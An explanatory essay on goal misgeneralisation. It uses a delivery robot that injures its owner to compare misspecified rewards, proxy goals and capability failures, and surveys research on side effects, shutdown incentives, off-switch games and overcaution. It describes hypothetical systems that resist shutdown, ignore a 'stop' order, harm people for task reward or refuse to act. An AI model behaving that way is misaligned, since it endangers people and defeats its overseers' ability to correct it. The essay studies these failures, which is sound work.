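# Goal misgeneralisation in deployed autonomous systems: could a self-driving robot harm its owner to finish a task?

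## The delivery robot and three ways it could hurt its owner

Goal misgeneralisation is a machine learning failure in which a trained system keeps its skills in a situation unlike those it met in training, but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback during training was correct. Here, a system has a "goal" when its actions amount to a competent attempt at some task, which implies neither desire nor malice. Whether this failure could lead a machine to injure someone is hard to settle, partly because quite different faults can cause the same injury.

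A thought experiment helps to distinguish them. A household's small self-driving robot comes up the front path to deliver a parcel. The owner is kneeling on the path, back to the gate, pulling weeds. The robot does not slow down. It knocks the owner over, carries on to the door and sets down the parcel. A neighbour who saw all of it could not tell what had gone wrong inside the robot, which depends on how it came to drive the way it does.

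### Reward, policy and training

Many robots that move among people learn how to move through reinforcement learning instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, usually in a simulator, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Reward is a number that the engineers' formula assigns to each moment of a trip. For example, *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that gains 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 20 for colliding with a person. When the gap to the nearest person is below 0.25 metres, the reward for that moment is 2.5 × (gap − 0.25), or minus half a point at five centimetres. The rest of the time, the robot earns 2 points for each metre of progress and loses 2 for each metre of retreat.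 The formula has no term for hitting a dog, damaging a flower bed or being rude to people.

The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. For Liu and colleagues the observation includes the robot's own position, speed and destination and the positions of the people around it, and the action is a velocity. In symbols, the policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward from each moment t onwards,

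R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Once training ends, the robot no longer uses the reward formula. On the front path, it runs the policy that training produced and does not look up the penalty for a collision. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) observes that, in general, a learned system's actions no longer depend on the objective used to train it. A good reward formula therefore protects the owner only to the extent that it shaped the policy, and it could do that only in situations that came up during training.

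No simulator can include every front path a delivery robot will encounter. The difference between the situations a robot meets in training and those it meets in use is called distribution shift, and some of it is currently unavoidable for robots that move among people. *RANGER* (2026), a paper on robot navigation among pedestrians, lists one source of it as a limitation: the simulated pedestrians do not fully respond to the robot, whereas real people and robots continually influence one another by yielding, negotiating for space and adapting as intentions change. Many policies still work after a shift of this kind, and others fail completely. Goal misgeneralisation is the unusual case in which the robot remains capable but pursues the wrong goal.

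### One injury, three explanations

In version A, the engineers wrote a reward that counts only delivery and speed. Suppose it pays 10 points for a parcel at the door and deducts 0.1 for every second of the trip. Steering round the owner adds eight seconds and loses 0.8 points, while shoving past adds two seconds and loses 0.2. The formula has no term for injury, so knocking the owner down scores best, and it would still score best if training had included a thousand examples of people kneeling in gardens. This reward is a misspecified objective, a reward or instruction that leaves out or misstates something its designers care about.

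Hardly anyone would put such a crude formula into a real robot, and the one from Liu and colleagues does penalise collisions. But milder forms of the trade-off do occur. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) compared several navigation methods and found that the one with the shortest travel time was also the most aggressive. The paper suggests that a user might choose it for package delivery, if the aggression was acceptable, and a more considerate method for elder care. That user would be making the trade-off knowingly, whereas a misspecified objective introduces the same kind of trade-off without anyone noticing.

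Even specialists can easily leave out a rule that everybody takes for granted. Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, found such an omission in a simulated test that other researchers already used. The robot had to cross a crowded square of 12 by 12 metres, but no rule stopped it from leaving the square and going round the crowd. An established learned policy did so in 16.1 per cent of its successful runs, and Li and Garcke's new policy did so in 19.8 per cent. They then put walls around the square and counted contact with them as a collision. The figures do not prove that training had taught the robots to exploit the gap, since a hand-written planner that learns nothing left the square in 31.8 per cent of its successful runs.

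Version B has a better reward. The robot loses 20 points for hitting a person, and the designers still endorse the formula on reflection. But during training, everyone stepped aside in good time whenever the robot came near. Training might then produce either of two policies. One delivers the parcel without hurting anyone, waiting or steering around people if it has to. The other drives briskly to the door. Because people always made way, both policies would earn the same reward, and in this version the robot happened to learn the second. Later, the owner is kneeling with their back turned and doesn't step aside. The robot detects a person and is able to steer around them, but it drives on because it learned to drive briskly to the door. This is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that earned the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

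Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem. A program learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the program may navigate skilfully to the red objects. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say the general hazard comes from features that stayed fixed throughout training. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book its user's meetings with friends in restaurants, and that keeps doing so when she would rather have video calls. The fixed feature in that example was the absence of a pandemic, and for the delivery robot on the front path it was people's habit of getting out of the way.

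Roboticists know about this problem. Liu and colleagues made the simulated people in their experiments react to each other but not to the robot. They explained that training might otherwise produce "an extremely aggressive policy in which the robot forces all humans to yield". The precaution is still in use. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls it "ghost mode". Li and Garcke adopt it too, and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) hides the robot from the simulated people during training and lets them see it only in testing. A robot trained this way is unlikely to fail as version B describes, because it has had to do all the dodging itself.

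However, Li and Garcke's simulator still has other fixed features. Its people are moving discs, so they cannot kneel, and they set off for a new destination as soon as they reach the old one. Any of these regularities could in principle make a proxy goal work in the simulator, but there is no estimate here of how often that happens.

The worry that Liu and colleagues express could also fall under either of the first two versions. If the designers mind people having to jump out of a robot's way, then a reward without a term for that is incomplete, and a pushy robot is a case of version A. If they mind only injuries, the reward was correct but the training situations were too narrow, which makes it version B. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so the classification depends on what the designers wanted.

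Version C can happen even when the reward and the robot's learned habits are good. The reward penalises injuries, the simulated people sometimes refused to move aside, and the robot learned to give way to anyone it recognises as a person. But it does not recognise the owner as one, perhaps because its vision software learned from upright people and does not register a low, rounded shape among the weeds. A robot that finds people by sensing their legs would presumably have trouble with somebody who is kneeling. This is a capability failure, meaning that the system does badly because it cannot perceive, predict or act well enough.

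Laboratory examples of capability failure tend to look like breakdowns. Shah and colleagues turned a game-playing program's view of its world upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a program whose view of the game they had corrupted by changing the contrast. The robot in version C shows no sign of a breakdown and rolls smoothly up the path to the door, as the brisk robot in version B does. The neighbour could tell the two apart only by checking what the robot's cameras and software had registered.

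Versions A and B are alignment failures, meaning that the robot was able to do what its designers intended but competently did something else. Version C is a capability failure. Only version B is goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct but the robot learned the wrong goal.

Version B is the one that shows goal misgeneralisation, but people often apply the term to version A, in which the robot runs over whoever is in the way because it "only cares about delivering the parcel". If the reward counted only delivery, a robot that pursues only delivery has carried its training goal into the new situation, and the mistake was in the goal the engineers set. The distinction matters because the versions need different repairs. Adding a penalty for injuries addresses version A but not version B, where the reward always included that penalty but it never came into play. Version B calls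 for training runs in which people stay where they are, and version C for a robot that can tell a kneeling person from a shrub.

### Where the term comes from

The distinction between generalising capabilities and generalising objectives predates the term "goal misgeneralisation". In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that, outside its training conditions, a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They were mainly concerned with systems that search internally for plans that score well on some objective of their own. They called the task of matching that learned objective to the training objective "inner alignment", and the task of matching the training objective to what the programmers want "outer alignment". Two months later Vladimir Mikulik, one of the group, separated the idea from internal search in a short note, *2-D Robustness*. The note treats robust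 capabilities and robust objectives as two separate axes and observes that total confusion in a new situation may be preferable to competent pursuit of a wrong objective. Koch, Langosco and colleagues published the first experiments built to show the failure in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used small video games, including one in which a program trained to fetch a coin ran past it to the end of the level, and called the result an "objective robustness failure". Two papers established the current name in 2022. Shah and colleagues gave a definition that covers any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning or internal search, and Langosco and colleagues, largely the team behind the 2021 experiments, used the new term in their title.

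DeepMind, the company where Shah and his co-authors worked, introduced the term to general readers in October 2022 with an article by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, whose title rules out version A. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, also treats "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" as separate ways in which a system can become misaligned, and it illustrates the second with the coin experiment. The report covers general-purpose AI, chiefly systems that produce text, images and computer code, so a term developed for small programs in mazes is now applied to systems that aren't robots.

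## Theory: how a narrow objective turns a person into an obstacle

In ordinary robotics, an obstacle is something to steer around. A typical route planner marks the space a person occupies as closed and searches for the quickest route through the remaining space. If it finds none, the robot stops. Treating people as obstacles in this sense is usually safe, because the planner excludes any route that runs through them.

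In another sense, a person is an obstacle to a task when the robot would score better by disregarding or removing them. The robot is then able to go through the person, and its objective penalises this little or not at all. The owner kneeling on the front path could be an obstacle in either sense, depending on what the robot's objective counts. Theoretical arguments about the second, dangerous sense assume a robot that reliably picks whichever action scores best on some objective. They apply equally whether engineers wrote that objective, as in version A, or training produced it as a proxy goal, as in version B.

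### Penalties and prohibitions

Suppose that a robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.05 points for each second the trip takes, and that the path is too narrow for it to go around its owner. If it waits for the owner to move, the trip takes 60 seconds and scores 10 − 3 = 7. If it pushes past, the trip takes 20 seconds and scores 10 − 1 = 9. The robot pushes past because doing so scores two points more and an injury to the owner would not reduce the score.

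The obvious fix is to subtract 1,000 points for an injury. If p is the robot's estimate of the chance that pushing past will cause one, the robot expects to score 9 − 1,000p by pushing and still 7 by waiting, so it waits whenever p is above 0.2 per cent. If the true risk is 1 per cent and the robot estimates it correctly, it expects −1 from pushing and waits, but if it wrongly estimates 0.1 per cent, it expects 8 and pushes.

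Forbidding a robot to hit people, instead of letting it trade injuries against seconds, can still fail if the robot underestimates the risk. Such a rule is a hard constraint, a limit the system may not cross however much reward crossing it would bring. But the robot cannot know in advance whether an action will hurt someone, so a workable rule has to rely on the robot's own estimate, for example "never take an action with an estimated injury risk above 0.5 per cent". That rule would still allow the action under the wrong estimate of 0.1 per cent.

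| Safeguard | Estimated risk of pushing (true risk 1%) | Score for waiting | Score for pushing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 7 | 9 | pushes |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1% | 7 | −1 | waits |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 0.1% | 7 | 8 | pushes |
| Limit of 0.5% | 1% | 7 | ruled out | waits |
| Limit of 0.5% | 0.1% | 7 | 9 | pushes |

The constraint does have an advantage over the penalty when the robot estimates the risk correctly. Suppose the parcel is urgent and each second of delay subtracts 0.5 from the score. Waiting then scores −20 and pushing past at a risk of 1 per cent scores −10, so a robot with only the penalty pushes past. A large enough deduction for delay can outweigh any fixed penalty in this way, but the 0.5 per cent limit would still stop the robot because it applies whatever the scores are.

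Designers could also raise the penalty. At 10,000 points, even the robot with the wrong estimate would wait, because pushing would score −1. However, it would also wait at any estimated risk above 0.02 per cent, and a robot that moves among people will constantly meet risks that small. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which deals mainly with shutting AI systems down, argues for scales of value on which no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another. A delivery robot built that way could compare injury risks first and count seconds only to break a tie. It would wait for the owner whenever it estimated a lower risk of injury from waiting than from pushing, even if both estimates were far too low. It might also never leave the depot, since every trip carries some risk.

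Self-driving cars already show milder overcaution. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that she often gets stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that has stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. None of these safeguards helps in version C, where the robot's estimate is exactly zero because its software has mistaken the owner for a shrub.

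### What the objective leaves out

Designers can also penalise only the harms they have thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses unforeseen harms as "negative side effects". In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designers can add a penalty for that, but the robot could damage many other things in the room, such as walls and electrical sockets, and listing them all may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives the robot no reason to protect the rest. The robot may then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand", like the two points on the front path.

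*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, includes people in the same problem. In its example, a robot moving a box should not break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into humans. Designers are less likely to forget people than vases, though, and the formula from Liu and colleagues does penalise hitting a person. The omissions that matter for people are probably subtler, such as having no penalty for backing someone against a gate or making them step into the road.

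Designers could penalise any change to the environment instead of listing harms, but Amodei and colleagues explain why "change" is hard to define. If the penalty measures how far the world has moved from its starting state, the robot has a reason to resist changes that other people make, such as the owner's weeding on the front path. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but suddenly doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for instance while carrying a heavy box. Another proposal is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings. However, one standard measure of influence captures precision more than consequences, so being able to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit.

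*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out conditions under which leaving something out of an objective must do damage. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. For a delivery robot, these might include speed, the owner's safety and the state of the garden. The robot's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

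Once the robot has settled in a state where it cannot raise its score, every attribute missing from its objective must be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources on an attribute that its objective includes, which would raise its score.

The main theorem shows that optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's overall utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact). The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

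Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four values, whose squares may add up to no more than 100. If all four are equal, each is 5 and the total is 20. If the system optimises only the first two, each rises to about 7.1, and if the other two drop to zero, the total is about 14.1. The loss stops there because this calculation doesn't allow values below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require neglected values to be able to fall much further, and a person's safety can fall a long way.

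The theorem describes a robot that optimises indefinitely and can reshape everything its owner cares about. A small robot on a short errand cannot do that. Nor does the theorem imply any harm to people who are not in the way, since their safety does not compete with speed. However, the exchange in the first proof still applies on the front path. While the owner is kneeling there, the robot can gain speed by giving up some of the owner's safety, and an objective that omits safety does not penalise this.

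Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain for the person. They admit that this is hard to do when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and unknown. Alternatively, the person can regularly revise the objective or switch the robot off. This works if the robot never wastes resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not hinder them from stepping in.

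### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot has no built-in instinct for survival, but it still has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful only as a means to something else. A delivery robot has the same reason to stay on, because it loses the 10 points for delivering the parcel if somebody switches it off at the gate.

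In the coffee argument, the owner is an obstacle because they can intervene, and the robot would gain by preventing that, whereas the robot on the front path merely disregarded an owner who was physically in the way. Of the arguments from narrow objectives, the coffee argument comes closest to describing a robot that acts against its owner on purpose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) generalises it, treating the possibility of human override as a hindrance to almost any goal, but limits the claim to systems that treat their goal as settled.

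The argument holds only if the robot's model of the world includes the switch and the chance that someone will press it, the robot has some action that prevents this, and nothing else in its objective outweighs the benefit of taking it. A robot like the one from Liu and colleagues, which observes positions and chooses velocities, does not represent a switch. It could at most learn to keep away from people who tend to stop it, and only if its training included such people.

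Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the last of these conditions. Staying switched on may help with one goal, but a system can have many goals, and they may include respect for what people want. We can't conclude that the system will resist shutdown without assumptions about what those goals are and how much each one weighs. Thorstad is criticising the claim that AI systems would be hard to shut down even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and a robot could injure one person on a garden path without being nearly that hard to shut down. But the criticism applies to small robots too, because the coffee argument works out the consequences of a narrow goal without establishing how often training produces one.

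Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to fill that gap in 2023 with a theorem that Thorstad sets out and rejects. They assume that a system behaves perfectly in every training situation, and that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits this behaviour. The system then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. Any reward function that favours shutting down can be altered by swapping its reward for being off with its reward for one of these revisitable states. The new function fits the training equally well, but a sufficiently patient system that had learned it would stay on. Each additional revisitable state allows another swap, so with enough of them the probability that the system favours shutdown can become as small as one likes.

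Thorstad objects that the reward functions are not equally likely. Training constrains what a system does in unfamiliar situations, because the system learns general features of the ones it has met. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either. This is a good objection, but it rests on evidence about today's leading AI models. A robot trained only among simulated moving discs has much less to generalise from. A system can also learn the wrong general feature, like the maze program that might head for red things instead of doors. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how a particular robot generalises.

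### When the objective rewards the means

The coffee robot's objective is too narrow, but its owner does want the coffee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that reward the steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant might infer that she likes vegetables, when she dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys sweet food, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

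Their mathematical model has three states, which can represent a delivery round. The robot spends most of its time driving, which earns nothing. Occasionally it reaches a customer's gate, where it loses 1 point, and from there it can deliver the parcel for a large reward before it has to start driving again. Suppose a delivery earns 100 points and the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a gate at each driving step. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

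Suppose the reward formula gives 5 points for each step at the gate, because being at a gate usually leads to a delivery. A robot that parks there earns 5 points per step, while one that completes its rounds earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The robot therefore parks at the gate forever. Under the true reward, it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result in this model.

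Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect, if the final reward is large enough and takes long enough to reach. They also show how the confusion can arise when a reward function is learned by the common method of asking people to choose between short pieces of behaviour. People tend to choose the piece that ends in a more promising situation, and the method wrongly treats that choice as evidence that they value the situation in itself.

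The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the mixture to be too strict for real settings. But they identify two features that should make other tasks vulnerable: the robot can rarely revisit the states that people really value, and it can easily revisit a stepping stone on the way to them. Delivery has both features, but a good formula can still avoid the problem. The formula from Liu and colleagues subtracts as much for retreat as it adds for progress, so the robot gains practically nothing by going back and forth.

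The robot at the gate injures nobody, but its customers never get their parcels. This mechanism would endanger the owner only if they got in the way of the behaviour the robot was rewarded for. For example, engineers might reward a robot for staying in motion because it has to move to deliver parcels. Waiting for the owner to move aside would then reduce its reward, even when the parcel was not urgent.

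### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

All these robots treat their objective as settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is built to serve its owner's preferences but does not know exactly what they are. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the owner. The owner knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value is. The robot can act without asking the owner, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and letting the owner either allow it or switch the robot off.

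Suppose the action is a short cut across the lawn, which is worth +5 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, since some owners would hate it. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 on average. If the robot defers, the owner allows the short cut when it is worth +5 and stops the robot when it is worth −10, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5. The robot gains 3 points on average by leaving its off switch alone, which is the average loss that the owner's veto prevents.

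The same reasoning holds for any probabilities. Without asking, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over its estimates. If it defers to an owner who always chooses correctly, it can expect E[max(U, 0)], which is never smaller and is larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that is nearly certain still gains from asking, but less. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5.

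The robot gains from deferring only if the owner's choice provides information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast an owner with a bolt of lightning, which could also stop the robot but would provide no such information. If the robot in the lawn example expected its owner to stop it at random half the time, deferring would be worth 0.25, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that models people as moving objects therefore has no reason of this kind to defer to them.

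### Mistaken owners and mistaken robots

Real owners make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say that showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. If the lawn's owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 3.5 − 6.5e, which beats acting alone as long as e is below about 46 per cent. But if the robot were 99 per cent sure that the short cut was worth +5, acting alone would be worth 4.85 and deferring 4.95 − 5.05e. The robot would then do better to act alone if the owner was wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time.

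Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimates of U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the owner allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should defer when Δ is positive, so deference depends on how unsure the robot is and how well the owner's decisions track what is really at stake. Making the robot as unsure as possible is not a solution, because a robot that knows too little about its owner's preferences is of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this cost grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

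The robot may also mishear a reliable owner. In Neth's second hotel example, asking beats booking by only half a point. By the same arithmetic, a misunderstanding in just over 1 per cent of cases would cancel that advantage. Neth adds that some reasonable ways of making decisions, including ones that give extra weight to the worst case, can lead a system to avoid information altogether.

Even a perfectly communicated yes or no is not always enough if the robot and its owner know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant about to delete some files. Only the assistant can see whether the deletion code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version is running. Running the old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running the new code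 gains 5 points on the new system and loses 5 on the old one, which crashes. If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on the new system, for an average of 1 point. They do better, averaging 1.75 points, if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The best arrangement for both therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

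Garber and colleagues also point out that the original result holds only if the robot loses nothing by asking. On the front path, waiting a minute at a penalty of 0.05 points per second would lose the robot 3 points, cancelling the whole gain from deferring in the lawn example. The owner is also facing away and may not know that the robot is there. To benefit from the off-switch result, the robot would first have to stop and get the owner's attention, and then treat silence as a refusal.

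A robot is harder to correct when its model of its owner is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied robots that infer what their owner wants from the orders they receive. With a correct model, such a robot can serve a fallible owner better than one that obeys every order. But in simulations where the model lacked some of the features the owner cared about, the robot disobeyed too often, and blind obedience would sometimes have served the owner better. If no set of preferences in its model makes an order sensible, the robot will not follow that order even once. A robot whose model left out injury could dismiss a shout of "stop" for this reason, so a robot designed to learn what its owner wants can still have the same omission as version A.

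Milli and colleagues suggest erring on the side of obedience for now. One way is to give the robot's model more features than it seems to need, which made their simulated robots more obedient. Another is a trial period during which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its own model would have led it to obey an owner's first order. If the model would not have done so nearly every time, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying.

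Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that designers can rely on the robot's model at all. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's reward model contains a sign error, which makes a potentially harmful action look best whatever the owner wants. In half of those cases the action is harmful, and the robot ignores the order to shut down and causes a loss of 50 points. The average loss is therefore 2.5 points, while the most anyone can gain in the game is 2, so no instructions from the owner can make the robot worth using.

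If the robot is instead programmed to obey the shutdown order directly, without consulting its reward model, the owner can get 1 point when it works properly and shut it down when it does not, for an average of 0.9. Carey therefore prefers systems that shut down as long as one small, verified part works. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the owner can give the order, it does so, and the expected loss returns.

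## Theory: telling a capability failure from an alignment failure

An investigator who arrives after the owner's fall has a record of where the robot drove and perhaps of what its sensors picked up. To identify the fault from that record, the investigator needs a checkable definition of goal misgeneralisation. Two papers from 2022 each provide one. The two definitions give the same result for versions A and B of the accident but different results for version C, in which the robot never registered a person.

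### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the policy earns little reward in the new situation and its behaviour there still looks like the pursuit of some reward. Checking the first condition requires only the designers' reward formula. To check the second, they use a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their aims, depending on which explanation works better.

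Orseau and colleagues call a system an agent when the best description of it names something it optimises, and a device when the best description is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is a device by this definition, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is better described as an agent. Its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat falls in between, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

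To compare the two descriptions, write τ for a trajectory, the record of what the system met and did. Langosco and colleagues then compute

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

The first line, the agent mixture, sums over every reward function R the investigator is willing to consider. Here η_agt(R) is how plausible R was before anyone saw the record, and p_agt(τ | R) is how likely a system pursuing R would be to behave as recorded. The second line, the device mixture, does the same for every fixed rule d. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its runs in the new situation. The same quantities also give evidence about which goal the policy is pursuing, since the plausibility of R given the record is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

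Langosco and colleagues tested this distinction on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each possible goal was to reach a particular square, and all were treated as equally plausible. An agent makes one of the best moves towards its goal except when it slips, and the calculation averages over every slip rate from 0 to 1. A device sees only what kind of square lies ahead and looks up its response in a fixed table, also with slips. They generated the routes by rule rather than by training a policy. The misgeneralising route goes straight to where the goal used to be. The capability-failure route wanders at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the one memorised path.

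| Route | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Correct behaviour in a new situation | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The figures are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable record, and each unit is a factor of about 2.7. For the misgeneralising route the gap is 15.9, which makes the record about 8 million times more probable if an agent produced it. For the capability failure the gap is 3 in the other direction, or a factor of about 20. If the investigator starts out undecided, the probability of an agent is

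p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)),

which gives about 5 per cent from these rounded figures, close to the 6.7 per cent in the table.

A system that takes the correct route looks just as much like an agent as one that misgeneralises, so only the reward separates them. The check was also easy, because the system it used as an example of capability failure mostly moved at random.

A robot rolling straight up a garden path would be much harder to classify. Suppose it crosses an open grid in 19 straight steps. If it is heading for the last square, this record has a probability of 1 in 20, averaged over slip rates. That square is one of about 400 possible goals, so the combined probability is roughly 1 in 8,000. A device needs only one entry in its table, "if the way ahead is empty, go forward". With four possible moves, the entry has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, and the slips again contribute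 1 in 20, so the combined probability is 1 in 80. The device is about a hundred times more probable. One straight trip therefore can't show that the robot was heading for the door. The investigator would need trips on which it had to turn or find another way round.

The formula from Langosco and colleagues makes the concept precise, but the calculation soon becomes impractical outside a small grid, and an investigator could not run it on a real delivery robot. Someone has to list the possible goals, decide how plausible each one is and work out how a system pursuing it would behave. If a delivery robot could seek, avoid or ignore each of 20 features of its surroundings, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, goals to consider, each with its own planning problem. One natural way to find out how a system pursuing a given reward behaves is to train one on that reward and watch it, but Langosco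 and colleagues say this is intractable in practice. They also say that a useful starting list of goals is generally hard to define.

### Could the robot have done the job?

Shah and colleagues avoid the calculation by comparing what a system does with what it could do. A system is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

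Their simplest example involves no neural network. Alice's assistant learns how to book her flights from her past choices, and it describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice hates stops, dislikes night flights and prefers to pay less. In both of the choices it sees, she took a night flight because it was the only one without a stop. Weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flying reproduce her choices, but so do +1, −5 and +2. An assistant that learns the second set will later book expensive night flights, the worst option for her. It was capable of choosing correctly, since changing two weights would have been enough, but it was not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three features records that.

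The two definitions differ most over capability. Langosco and colleagues require purposeful behaviour and a low reward, while Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have done what its designers intended. Shah and colleagues also allow behaviour to be consistent with several goals at once. Neither definition requires the system to represent its goal internally.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
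|---|---|---|
| Version A: the reward omits injury | No, because the robot's reward is high | No, because the robot does what its reward asks |
| Version B: the robot learned to drive briskly to the door | Yes | Yes |
| Version C: the robot did not register a person | Yes, if its driving looks purposeful | No, unless quick tuning would fix its vision |

In version A, the robot earns the best available score by shoving its owner. In version B, if a delivery earns 10 points and a collision loses 20, the run ends at about −10, when waiting would have earned nearly 10. Langosco and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that a system that exploits a faulty reward scores well on it, whereas one with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly.

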